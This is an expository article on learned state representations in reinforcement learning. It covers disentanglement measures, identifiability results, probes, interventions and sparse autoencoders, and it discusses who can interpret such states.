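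### Relabelling the state

Take a trained encoder $\phi$ and an invertible map $T$, meaning one whose output always determines its input. $T$ might swap two numbers, rotate the state or bend it. The new encoder $T \circ \phi$ keeps exactly the same information as the old one, and the second network in each family can adapt to it:

- A decoder can undo $T$ and then draw the same image as before.
- An inverse model can undo $T$ for both states and then predict the same action.
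- A transition model can undo $T$, make its old prediction, and apply $T$ to the result.

The reconstruction and action-prediction losses don't change. A forward loss of zero stays at zero, but a nonzero forward loss changes if $T$ stretches or shrinks the state. Rotations and reflections leave it unchanged. The second network must be flexible enough to undo $T$. A linear decoder, for instance, can undo any rotation but not a bend. The policy is also a network, so it can usually adapt in the same way without losing reward.

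The robotic priors use no second network, but slowness, proportionality, repeatability and causality depend only on how far apart two states are, how large a change is, and how much two changes differ. Rotating or reflecting the states changes none of these.

Suppose an encoder outputs the robot's coordinates $(x, y)$, and we rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{x - y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{x + y}{\sqrt{2}}$$

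The robot stands at (2, 1), steps east to the target at (3, 1) and earns a reward of 1. It then tries to step east again, but the wall blocks it and it earns 0. These two moments give the following losses, without weights:

| | State $(x, y)$ | State $(u, v)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) |
| Before the second step | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| Change during the first step | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
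| Change during the second step | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Slowness | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Proportionality | 1 | 1 |
| Repeatability | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Causality | 0.37 | 0.37 |

After the rotation, a step east raises both numbers, so a rise in $u$ doesn't by itself show whether the robot went east or south. The position can still be recovered exactly, since $x = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $y = (v-u)/\sqrt{2}$. Any other angle would give the same losses, so the angle that training produces can depend on chance factors such as the random initial weights.

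Penalizing correlations between dimensions doesn't help here. If the robot visits a square floor evenly, $x$ and $y$ have equal variance and no correlation, and so do $u$ and $v$.

### Measuring how mixed a state is

Researchers have many scores for disentanglement, the property that each dimension follows one factor. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) compared six of them.

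| Measure | What it checks |
|---|---|
| BetaVAE | How accurately a linear classifier can tell which factor stayed fixed across a set of examples |
| FactorVAE | The same, with a majority vote instead of a linear classifier |
| Mutual Information Gap (MIG) | For each factor, how much more information the best dimension carries about it than the second best |
| SAP | For each factor, how much better the best dimension predicts it than the second best |
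| Modularity | Whether each dimension depends on at most one factor |
| DCI Disentanglement | How unevenly the dimensions contribute to predictions of the factors |

On the evenly visited floor, the state $(x, y)$ has a MIG of 1, because one dimension carries all the information about each coordinate and the other carries none. The rotated state has a MIG of 0, because $u$ and $v$ carry equal amounts of information about $x$. The measures can disagree. A state $(x, x, y)$ is perfectly modular, but its gap for $x$ is 0 because two dimensions are equally informative. In the experiments by Locatello and colleagues, all the measures except Modularity tended to be correlated, though only mildly on some data sets.

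A probe that combines several dimensions can't detect whether the true factors are mixed across them. In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) used two separate scores on four simulated control tasks. To measure how much of the true state the learned state contained, they used the $R^2$ of a nonlinear probe. To measure how well individual dimensions matched the true factors, they paired each factor with one dimension and averaged the correlations of the pairs. On one task, a world model called PLDM had an $R^2$ of 0.989 but an average correlation of only 0.485, so its learned state contained nearly all the information in the true state, but its individual dimensions matched the factors poorly.

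These measures all require the true factors, which the designer of a reinforcement learning agent may not know. In the master's thesis *Learning Disentangled Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Self-Supervised Learning*, Raman (2025) adds that the training data depend on the policy and drift towards high-reward situations. For example, a trained robot spends much of its time near the target, so its own position helps predict the target's. The MIG would then fall below 1 even for an encoder that gave every coordinate its own dimension.

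### Losses that prefer certain axes

A loss can fix the axes if its formula refers to a particular dimension. The controllability loss links the first component of the action to the first dimension of the state. Suppose this action component pushes the robot east or west, has a variance of 1, and changes the eastward velocity by its own value. If the first dimension of the state is the eastward velocity, the covariance in the loss is 1 and the loss is $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. Rotating the state by 45 degrees reduces the covariance to 0.71 and raises the loss to 0.49, so training favours the original axes.

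The variational autoencoder also favors some axes. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, prove that its idealized objective stays the same under any rotation of the state. In practice, though, the encoder adds independent noise to each dimension, an assumption called the diagonal posterior. Rotating the state would usually correlate the noise, which such an encoder can't represent.

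They work through an example with two latent numbers and a linear decoder that produces three pixels, $4x + y$, $-3x + y$ and $5x - y$. Noise in the state, with variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, causes an expected squared error of

$$50\,\sigma_x^2 + 3\,\sigma_y^2$$

The penalty term in the loss increases with precision, so we can treat the total precision as fixed by setting $\sigma_x \sigma_y = 1$. The lowest possible error is 24.5, which the encoder reaches by giving most of the precision to $x$, because $x$ affects the pixels more. After a 45-degree rotation, the error becomes $30.5\,\sigma_1^2 + 22.5\,\sigma_2^2$. Both dimensions now need precision, and the lowest error rises to 52.4.

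The loss therefore favours axes whose effects on the image are perpendicular, much as principal component analysis does. These needn't be the axes a person would choose. Even in this example, turning the axes by about 5 degrees from $(x, y)$ lowers the error further, to 23.2. This effect also disappears when two factors change the image equally strongly. In the arena, a small movement east changes about as many pixels as a small movement north, so this mechanism doesn't favour $(x, y)$ over $(u, v)$.

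Experiments show both the effect and its limits. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, a beta-VAE had an average disentanglement score of 0.33 out of 1. A version that could represent correlated noise scored 0.12, and a plain autoencoder scored 0.09. On artificial data with a linear renderer, the three models scored 0.99, 0.71 and 0.71. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) reports the same tendency toward principal components in factor analysis, a classical linear model.

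### The impossibility result

Locatello and colleagues prove that the problem goes beyond rotations and beyond any particular loss. Suppose the true factors $z$ are independent and there are at least two of them. Then there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, yet every output of $f$ depends on every factor:

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

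Two different processes can produce the same images equally often. The first samples the factors $z$ and renders an image from them. The second samples $\hat z = f(z)$, inverts $f$ to recover $z$, and renders the image in the same way. An encoder that separates the factors of the first process must mix those of the second, and the images alone cannot show which process produced them.

For factors with a standard normal distribution, $f$ can be a rotation. If the robot is equally likely to be anywhere on a square floor, a rotation alone doesn't work, because it turns the square into a diamond. But we can stretch each coordinate separately until it has a normal distribution, rotate the result by 45 degrees, and then undo the stretching. The new coordinates fill the same square evenly, and each depends on both of the old ones.

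The theorem covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. Their follow-up, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), notes that even unlimited data would not remove the ambiguity. It adds that the theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, because a particular model may naturally settle on the right solution. For instance, the stretched and rotated floor would need a strange renderer, and a network might learn the ordinary one more easily. The designer is then relying on an assumption about the network and the world as well as on the images.

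To see how well such assumptions work, they trained more than 12,000 models: six variants of the variational autoencoder, each with six strengths of the extra penalty and 50 random seeds, on seven sets of labelled images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. The seed had enough effect that a model with poor settings often scored higher than one with good settings.

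The study also found no way to recognize a good run without labels. Reconstruction error and other label-free scores showed no consistent relationship with disentanglement. With a new seed, the settings that had done best on one data set and measure did at least as well as randomly chosen settings in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 54.9% when the data set and measure also changed. A developer who retrains an encoder therefore can't assume that the third number in its output still represents the same property.

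The study also found no reliable evidence that disentangled states let later models learn from fewer examples. This finding is weaker, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge, because few of their models were well disentangled. The study also used still images, with no actions or rewards.

### What time and actions add

Lesort and colleagues listed time scales and controllable factors among the possible cues, and Locatello and colleagues later suggested using interaction, time or weak supervision. Later identifiability theorems make these suggestions precise. Each theorem states its assumptions about the world and the training objective, and which relabellings remain possible under them.

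Time alone can remove the bends but leave the rotations. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, studied LeJEPA, which gives neighbouring observations similar states while keeping the states normally distributed. They assume that the true factors are independent and normally distributed, and that each one changes gradually, with a correlation $\rho$ between one observation and the next. A linear feature of the factors keeps this correlation, while its quadratic part has a correlation of only $\rho^2$. With $\rho = 0.9$, that is 0.81. Bending the state therefore makes neighbouring observations less similar, and the best encoder has the form

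$$\phi(o) = Qz$$

where $Q$ is some rotation or reflection. Which one it is remains unknown, because a standard normal distribution looks the same from every angle.

They also prove that, for independent factors with additive noise, only a normal distribution guarantees a linear result. An agent's data rarely meet these conditions. For a simulated arm with two joints, they trained one encoder on normally distributed joint angles and another on the movements of a trained agent. The first reached an $R^2$ of 0.95 between the true and learned states. The second never exceeded 0.5, but the agent's data violated several assumptions at once, so the distribution may not be the only cause.

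Klindt and colleagues show that the unknown rotation does not change which actions a planner chooses, as long as the costs depend only on things that rotation preserves, such as the distance to a goal. The agent can therefore plan just as well with axes that mean nothing to a person.

Adding actions to a forward model doesn't necessarily fix the axes either. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, assume linear dynamics $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t + \xi_t$ with normally distributed states, actions and noise, and observations that fully determine the state. For every rotation $Q$, the encoder that outputs $Qz$ reaches the same minimum loss, as long as the predictor is

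$$F_Q(s, a) = QAQ^\top s + QB\,a$$

Under two further conditions, these are the only solutions, so the data determine the state and its dynamics up to one shared rotation. First, the actions must still vary in every direction once the state is known. Second, even the least predictable direction of the state must be more predictable than any nonlinear feature. For example, if the most predictable direction has a predictability score of 0.9, its square can score 0.81, so the learned state could include this useless quadratic feature instead of a direction that scores only 0.7.

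Liu and colleagues use actions to prove a stronger result, that each learned dimension matches one true factor, up to reordering the dimensions and stretching each one separately. Their theorem assumes invertible observations and independent noise in each factor. For $d$ factors, it also needs at least $2d + 1$ actions that change the factors' behaviour in sufficiently different ways. In the version with normally distributed noise, the actions must change both the average and the noise level of each factor's movement. Actions only shift the average in the setting of Zhang and colleagues, which may explain why the rotation remains undetermined there. The practical model by Liu and colleagues also predicts a separate average and noise level for each dimension, so it treats the axes as special, as the diagonal posterior does.

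In simulations, the average correlation between factors and their matched dimensions rose from 0.86 with five action settings to 0.96 with fifty. Hiding part of the observation reduced the correlation from 0.96 to 0.53.

The arena doesn't meet these conditions. The robot's two coordinates would require five actions, and the robot has only four. Including the target's coordinates raises the minimum to nine, but no number of actions would be enough, because none of them affects how the target behaves.

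Changes in the environment, like changes in action, can help identify the underlying factors. *TRACE* (2026) assumes that observations are invertible and come from several domains in which the factors evolve differently enough. It recovers the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each, which can stretch a factor's values or reverse their direction.

### Sparse effects

A step east changes one number in the state $(x, y)$ but two in $(u, v)$. With columns for steps east, west, north and south, the matrices of action effects are

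$$U_{xy} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U_{uv} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & -0.71 & -0.71 & 0.71 \\ 0.71 & -0.71 & 0.71 & -0.71 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first has four non-zero entries and the second has eight. A loss that counts the non-zero entries, or approximates the count, would therefore be lower for $(x, y)$.

Lachapelle and co-workers developed this idea into a theory of mechanism sparsity. Their result, as restated in *World Action Verifier* (2026), assumes a smooth, invertible renderer and a world in which each factor depends on only a few earlier factors and actions. If the pattern of these dependencies meets further conditions, the factors can be recovered up to their order and a separate transformation of each. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves a stronger guarantee for the parameters of systems whose dependencies change with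 the state, as when a robot affects a box only while touching it. It supports the theory with experiments in four synthetic domains. Raman's thesis applies a similar assumption by training a mask that limits which dimensions can influence each dimension at the next step.

Interventions by someone other than the agent can provide the same kind of evidence. *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings* (2025) describes the principle that an intervention usually changes only a few of a system's mechanisms. If the assistant moves the target while the robot stands still, only the numbers for the target should change. This could distinguish the target from the robot, which the robot's own actions can't do.

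Sparsity constraints can also apply to what the agent responds to. *CausalWAM* (2026) limits how many state dimensions each component of an action can depend on. A small enough limit identifies which factors each component depends on, up to the order of the factors.

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) looks instead at which parts of the observation each factor affects. The method starts from a state that is correct up to a rotation, as LeJEPA can provide, and chooses the rotation for which the fewest observed variables depend on each dimension. The paper gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup without moving a nearby knife. If one dimension mixes the two positions, changing it to move the cup also moves the knife.

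Their theorem shows that every factor can be recovered, up to order and sign, without a decoder or labels. The main condition is that no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables, where a factor's set includes every variable it affects in any situation. The theorem also assumes that effects do not cancel by coincidence. The main condition suits observations in which position and colour affect different variables, but in the pixels of the arena it fails for the factors the task requires, which are the coordinates of the robot and the target. The robot can go anywhere on the floor, so its two coordinates affect the same set of pixels, and the target's coordinates affect those pixels too.

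### Symmetries and interaction

Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, start from a different definition of disentanglement, which Higgins and co-workers proposed a year earlier. Under this definition, each transformation, such as moving sideways, moving up or changing colour, must have a matching effect on the learned state. Each independent group of transformations must affect only its own part of the state.

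Still images can't show what the transformations do. Suppose one action always changes an agent to the next colour in a fixed order, which is red, green, blue in one world and red, blue, green in another. Both worlds can produce the same set of images, so an encoder trained on images alone can't learn the effect of the action. It has to be trained on transitions that include the action.

They tested this in a simple world where an agent moves in two dimensions and reappears on the opposite side when it crosses an edge. A variational autoencoder trained on still images recovered the agent's two coordinates, apart from their scale. It did not learn how actions changed those coordinates, so a second network learned that from transitions. Their argument therefore shows that interaction is necessary under this definition, but the learned axes can sometimes match the true coordinates without it.

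They also prove that two numbers aren't enough if every action must have a linear effect. Each coordinate wraps around, so it needs two numbers, as the angle of a pole does, and the whole state needs four. A variational autoencoder given four dimensions used only two. To make the model use all four, they added a linear transition model in which horizontal moves could change only the first two numbers and vertical moves only the last two. The designer therefore assigned the dimensions in advance, much as with the controllability loss.

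### Factors without names

Suppose an encoder in the arena gives each of the four coordinates its own number, and only their order and signs are unknown. There are 24 possible orders and 16 combinations of signs, so there are 384 ways to read the same state. The scale is also unknown under the theorems that allow each number to be stretched. AC-State's guarantee also doesn't determine which code belongs to which position.

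*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) treats models that differ only in the order or scale of their factors as equivalent, because these changes can leave the learned mechanisms unchanged. Part of a state can be read as a named attribute only if the transformations that remain possible also don't mix that part with others. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) infers actions from data without action labels, and recovers the set of actions but not their labels. To determine the labels, it assumes that they are already known for some observations.

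Someone who knows the room can work out what each number measures by moving the robot by hand and watching the numbers change, but it may not be a familiar quantity. If the robot's four actions were diagonal steps, the sparsest state would be the diagonal coordinates $(u, v)$ rather than $(x, y)$. These two numbers would be perfectly disentangled, but neither would be the robot's east-west or north-south position.

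## Does a readable state explain what the agent does?

A developer who knows what every number in a learned state measures still has to find out what the policy does with them. She can map the whole policy if the state has two numbers, but not if it has dozens. In that case, the best way to find out which ones matter is to change them and watch the agent. In the video game Pong, agents with access to the ball's position turned out to be following the opponent's paddle.

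### From the image to the goal

To explain why the arena robot drove west, a developer has to examine three links:

- from the observation to the state: whether the numbers for the target really depend on the target
- from the state to the action: whether the policy uses those numbers, and how
- from the action to the goal: whether driving west serves the purpose the designer had in mind.

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar division by Glanois and co-workers, who separate explanations of the agent's inputs, of the environment's transitions, and of the preference for one action over another. Dazeley and co-workers' framework includes goals and expectations among the causes of behaviour, but Qing and colleagues note that existing methods mostly cover perception and action.

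### Mapping a policy over two numbers

The link from state to action is easiest to examine when the state has very few dimensions. Suppose the target never moves, the encoder outputs only the robot's two coordinates, and the policy has no other input. The developer can compute the policy's action at each point on a 50 by 50 grid over the state space and colour the point by that action. In an arena 5 metres wide, these 2,500 points map the whole policy at a resolution of about 10 centimetres. The region coloured for "west" should lie to the east of the target. If part of it lies to the west, the developer knows before running the robot that it will drive away from the target there.

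The map also shows what would have to change for the robot to act differently. Saulières calls this a counterfactual explanation and notes that such explanations are rare in reinforcement learning. With the map, the developer only has to measure the distance from the robot's point to the nearest region of another colour.

Some points on the grid may not correspond to any real situation. For instance, a pendulum's learned positions form a circle, so the actions the policy would choose in the middle of the map don't affect what the agent does. Plotting the encoded training images on top of the map shows which parts to ignore. The grid can also miss a region narrower than the distance between its points.

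If the target moves between runs, the state needs four numbers, and the same spacing takes 6.25 million queries. A computer can handle that, but a person would have to look through 2,500 maps, one for each position of the target. With 64 numbers, no such map is possible, because trying even two values for each number would take $2^{64}$ queries, or about 585,000 years at a million queries per second. The developer could still map two of the numbers while holding the other 62 fixed, but the map would be valid only for those fixed values.

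Another option is to train a decision tree to imitate the policy. Saulières lists 17 works that do this. A person can follow a tree's branches even when the state is too large to map, although the tree may not match the original network in every state.

### Following the wrong paddle

A plot of the learned state can look perfect even when the encoder relies on a background cue. Suppose all the training images come from mornings when the robot moved from west to east as the sun brightened the floor. An encoder that measures only brightness would produce a number that tracks the robot's east-west position in these images. If someone put the robot by the west wall at noon, the number would place it in the east. The policy map would still be correct, but the robot would take the action meant for the other side of the arena.

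A policy can also ignore a variable that the state contains. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found an example in Pong, where the agent and a computer-controlled opponent each move a paddle up and down to return a ball. Their agents, called SCoBots, are designed to have a state that people can read. It lists the objects on the screen, their properties, such as position, and relations between them that fixed formulas compute, such as distance and speed. The objects came from the game's memory, so the link from observation to state was almost perfect. A small neural network learned to choose actions from this state, and the researchers then converted the network into a decision tree.

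The agents averaged 17.2 points, more than agents trained on images (16.4) and human players (14.6), so their scores did not reveal a problem. However, the tree showed that an agent chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, and the correlation between the vertical positions of that paddle and the ball was 99.6%. Delfosse and colleagues add that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide than the ball.

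They tested this explanation by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the SCoBots and the agents trained on images fell to about the level of random play. But hiding the opponent also makes the screen look unlike anything in training, which could itself confuse an agent. A second test reduces this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it after it returns the ball.

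The results also cast doubt on saliency maps, which had not revealed that the agents trained on images couldn't play Pong without seeing the opponent. The maps had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked like a sensible basis for playing the game.

The remedy was simply to train agents without the opponent in their state. These agents scored 17.5 and could also play when the opponent was invisible. Removing the opponent was possible because it had its own labelled entries in the state. The learned states of the three-wheeled robot would have had no such entry to delete, because changing one dimension could move both the robot and the target in the reconstructed image.

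### Probes and their controls

When a variable is spread across many dimensions, looking at them one at a time shows little. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, attribute this spreading to superposition: a network represents more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes several quantities. A probe can still recover the variable by combining numbers. To assign a state $s$ to one of several classes, a linear probe computes a score for each class $k$,

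$$l_k = w_k^\top s,$$

and picks the class with the highest score. Training finds the vectors $w_k$, each of which is a direction in the state.

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the agent has learned, so researchers compare it with controls.

| Control | Explanation that it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The same probe on the raw observation | The probe works out the variable itself |
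| The same probe on an untrained copy of the network | The variable passes through the network regardless of training |
| Shuffled labels | The probe is flexible enough to fit anything |
| Random directions in the state | Almost any direction would do |
| New starting positions or tasks | The probe fits only the situations it trained on |

None of these controls shows that the policy uses the variable. In Pong, a linear probe could predict the ball's height from the opponent's paddle alone with an $R^2$ (the squared correlation) of about 0.99. The probe could therefore predict the ball's height accurately even from a state that contained the paddle but not the ball.

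A policy can also ignore a variable that really is in the state. Suppose the policy steps east whenever $p^\top s$ is positive, and a probe reads the target's position along the direction $w$. Moving the state a distance $\delta$ along $w$ changes the policy's score by

$$p^\top(s + \delta w) - p^\top s = \delta\, p^\top w.$$

If the two directions are perpendicular, the change is zero, no matter how accurate the probe is.

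Changing a variable in the learned state, such as the target's position in the arena robot's state, can show whether the policy uses that variable. If the probe's direction matters to the policy, moving the state along it should change the action in the way expected from the variable's meaning. The experiment also needs random changes of the same size as a control, because any large disturbance may alter what an agent does.

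### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) used probes and interventions to test whether an agent without an explicit model of its environment can plan ahead. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle on an 8-by-8 grid in which it has to push four boxes onto four targets, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

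The agent's network, known as DRC, has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for every square. The three layers together hold 6,144 numbers, while the observation has only 448, so the design did not produce a compact state. The researchers had to look for readable information in the trained network.

They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so they recorded complete games, 3,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The smallest probes had 160 parameters and used only the 32 numbers for the square being predicted.

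These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw observation. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to their input helped little, although it helped the observation probes considerably. This suggests that the agent stores information about each square in the numbers for that square. The raw-observation control is fairly weak, since each square of the observation shows only its own contents. Beating it shows that the network has combined information from across the board, but not that the agent acts on that information.

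When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They then made the agent wait five steps before its first move, and the decoded routes became better predictions of what it went on to do. In one set of puzzles, pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor the agent needs to enter. The agent solved at least half of these without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three waiting steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. This would be expected if the agent searched along the corridor a little at a time.

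Bush and colleagues show five examples in which a wall disappears and opens a shorter route. In two of them, the decoded plan stays the same.

For the interventions, they designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. At each step they added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory of the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box had set off along it:

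$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ is the memory for the square at $(x, y)$. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. The table shows success rates for 200 puzzles of each type, averaged over five probes. The random vectors had about the same length as the trained ones.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random vector | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random vector |
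|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In most cases, the random vectors sent the agent or the box the long way round about 30% of the time, and for the agent's route their success varied greatly from one vector to another. A few successful interventions would therefore have proved little without this comparison. The trained vectors did clearly better in every layer, though the margin for the box's route in layer 1 is modest.

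Rerouting makes the agent play worse, but a crude disturbance can do that too. A further test on 200 corridor puzzles that the agent never solves without waiting time provides stronger evidence. Adding the vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, enabled the agent to solve puzzles that it otherwise failed.

This test also shows that decodable information doesn't always affect behaviour. Probes could read the direction of box pushes about equally well from all three layers. But in the corridor puzzles, adding the box vector to layer 2 worked no better than adding a random vector. Adding it to layer 3 worked much better than adding the agent's vector there. The same kind of change to layer 2 had rerouted boxes in 72.7% of the earlier puzzles, so whether the agent uses the information in a layer can depend on the situation.

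The evidence that this agent plans is strong, but Sokoban suits the method unusually well because the network's memory has the same layout as the board and the researchers could guess which two questions to ask. They also found signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Searching without a list of questions

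A probe finds only what the researcher thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks a network's activations into many features without labels. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, u_i,$$

where each feature $i$ has its own direction $u_i$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

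so only a few features are active at any one time. *Steering LLMs?*, a study of language models, describes the result as a set of linear probes without known labels (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026).

Unlike the autoencoders that produce learned states, a sparse autoencoder usually has more features than the activation has dimensions, and researchers train it after the policy has finished learning. The policy doesn't act on the features unless someone feeds them back in.

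*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to an agent trained partly by reinforcement learning. The agent had to put shapes into four buckets according to one of two hidden rules, and was told only whether each move was accepted. No shape belonged in the same bucket under both rules, so one rejected move was enough to identify the right rule. One of the autoencoder's features was active when the agent put a circle in bucket 1 at the beginning of a game. These moves succeeded about half the time, as expected if the agent was trying out one of the rules.

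At least one of the features selected for a bucket was active every time the agent chose that bucket. But when at least one was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51% of the time. For shapes, the features covered 79% of the relevant decisions and were right 72% of the time. The training loss also included a term for predicting the agent's action scores, which encourages features that follow its choices. Because Tan and colleagues analysed saved activations, their results don't show whether the features affect what the agent does.

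Ahmed and colleagues tested this in simulation on three vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements and usually learn from demonstrations rather than rewards. They used a fixed rule to give a feature a name such as "gripper closing next" if the name was true nearly every time the feature was active. The name then had to hold at least 90% of the time on new recordings. For the policy OpenVLA, the same rule produced no names when applied to individual neurons, random directions, shuffled labels or features from an untrained copy.

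The researchers then clamped features, holding each one at a high value while the robot moved. In OpenVLA, clamping worked for 12 of 14 movement features. For those 12, it raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random directions in the model's activations had hardly any effect. In another policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, clamping the feature named for movement in the $+x$ direction reduced that movement from 36% of steps to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. The name matched what the robot was about to do, and the feature affected the movement, but anyone using the name to steer the robot would have sent it the wrong way.

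Named features can also help locate a fault. If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, the policy may have estimated the bowl's position wrongly or chosen to close too early. Ahmed and colleagues diagnose the second fault if "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not. Their automatic diagnoses gave the right failure type for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, which they attribute to the limited set of concepts available for naming features.

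Researchers disagree about how general such features are. According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier study by Swann and co-workers found that at most one feature in ten was general, while the others responded to narrow sets of episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this result depends on how the study trained and named its features. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) also cautions against assuming that a policy's features will be perfectly disentangled, and scores them against events observed in the robot's behaviour.

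A simpler causal test is to remove part of the network. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained game-playing agents on top of image-processing layers with fixed random weights. In a deterministic version of Pong, only one to three of the next layer's 64 neurons were active, although no loss encouraged this. When the image-processing layers were also trained, 55 to 64 neurons were active. Removing the active neurons reduced play to a random level in four games.

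This shows that the agent needs those neurons, which is unsurprising if they carry everything it receives from the image, but it doesn't show what they represent. A neuron that followed the ball and one that followed the opponent's paddle could both produce the same collapse. With so few active neurons, though, a developer could map the rest of the policy much as they could with a two-number state.

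### From the action to the goal

Neither a policy map nor an intervention on the state is enough to identify the goal. If the target was in the north-east corner throughout training, a policy that heads for the target and one that heads for the corner have identical maps. The developer has to move the target to tell them apart. Delfosse and colleagues describe an experiment by di Langosco and co-workers in which agents learned to play the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still headed for the end of the level.

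A designer can also write a reward that doesn't match their purpose. In the game Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues wanted their agent to pass between pairs of flags, so they added a reward based on its distance from the flags. The agent learned to stop between them. It went down the slope only after they added another reward for speed.

In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but the agents stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues explain that punching earns more reward than climbing, but their own scores make this less certain. Agents given an extra reward for approaching the joey completed the level and averaged 4,050 points, while those without it averaged 2,777. If both figures count only the game's own points, the agents may have settled on punching before they discovered a better strategy. The researchers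 recognized punching as a mistake because they had read the game's description, not because anything in the readable state or the decision tree marked it as one.

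## Who has to interpret a learned state, and how do they do it?

Interpreting a learned state takes knowledge that is usually split between developers and domain experts. Developers know how the encoder works and can test it, while domain experts know what the images show and which mistakes matter. Researchers have built several visualization tools to help. In two small studies, machine learning specialists used such tools to form plausible hypotheses about what an agent had learned, but neither study included laypeople.

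### Five audiences

Heuillet and colleagues distinguish five audiences for explanations of machine learning, following Barredo Arrieta and co-workers. The last column below applies their scheme to a company that uses the arena robot to fetch goods.

| Audience | Why they want an explanation | A question they might ask about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, including researchers | To improve the product and do research | Does the learned state lose the target anywhere on the floor? |
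| Domain experts who work with the model | To decide whether to trust it and to gain scientific knowledge | Does the robot notice when the floor is wet? |
| Users affected by its decisions | To understand their situation and check that decisions are fair | Why did the robot fetch another customer's order first? |
| Executives | To assess compliance and understand how the company uses AI | Could the state record people who walk past the camera? |
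| Regulators | To certify and audit the system | Which tests show that the robot stops for people? |

A plot of learned states helps most with the developer's question. It wouldn't help much with the customer's question, because its answer depends on the policy and on how the company ranks its orders.

The survey also assigns an audience to each of the 15 works in its summary of the literature. It lists experts for fourteen of them, users for five, executives for two, and regulators for none. It names experts as the audience for state representation learning, and it defines experts as people such as doctors and insurance agents. But robotics researchers built the state plot to help other researchers develop encoders, and the survey counts researchers as developers.

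The survey's discussion concludes that representation learning and some related approaches improve interpretability "in a mathematical sense" but don't give end users concrete explanations, because they mostly serve technical experts and researchers.

This is consistent with the hope, expressed in the survey and by Lesort and colleagues, that people will find short states easier to interpret. Lesort and colleagues write that learned features often correspond to a physical quantity, such as a position, distance or angle. To benefit from this, a person has to find which number in the state tracks the quantity and check that they match. Researchers do this routinely, but a customer waiting for a delivery can't.

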